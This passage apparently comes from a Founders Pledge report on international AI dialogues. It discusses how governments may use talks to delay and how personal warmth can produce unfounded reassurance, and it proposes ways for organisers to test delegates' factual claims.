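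A government can also **use talks to delay**. It might ask its rival to postpone new rules or controls until the next round, then postpone the round. Dates and specific tasks make this easier to spot. If two states agree to exchange the names of duty officers by 1 March, it will be clear on 2 March whether they have. Founders Pledge asks whether funders could similarly make multi-year grants depend on agreed signs of progress, but has not worked out how. A state's simplest protection is to keep taking the precautions it needs whatever the talks produce, such as requiring its own companies to report incidents.

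The last harm is **unfounded reassurance**, which personal warmth can make worse. The Palestinian participant who compared academics with negotiators warned that friendship can make a delegate forget a real clash of interests. Critics of contact theory similarly say that pleasant meetings can create an illusion of a solution while the underlying inequality remains. In an AI dialogue, a delegation might come home impressed by a Chinese laboratory's safety team and never learn that managers had overruled it.

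Founders Pledge proposes that organisers ask for evidence when someone makes a factual claim, and tell officials plainly when none was offered. They should also ask participants after each meeting what they now believe and why, and compare the answers with reports from other dialogues and with outside data. If delegates at separate meetings describe a testing procedure in the same words, organisers could ask each of them for an example of a model that failed the test, to see whether they are reciting a script. Organisers seldom make such comparisons now, because coordination between dialogues is limited and improvised.
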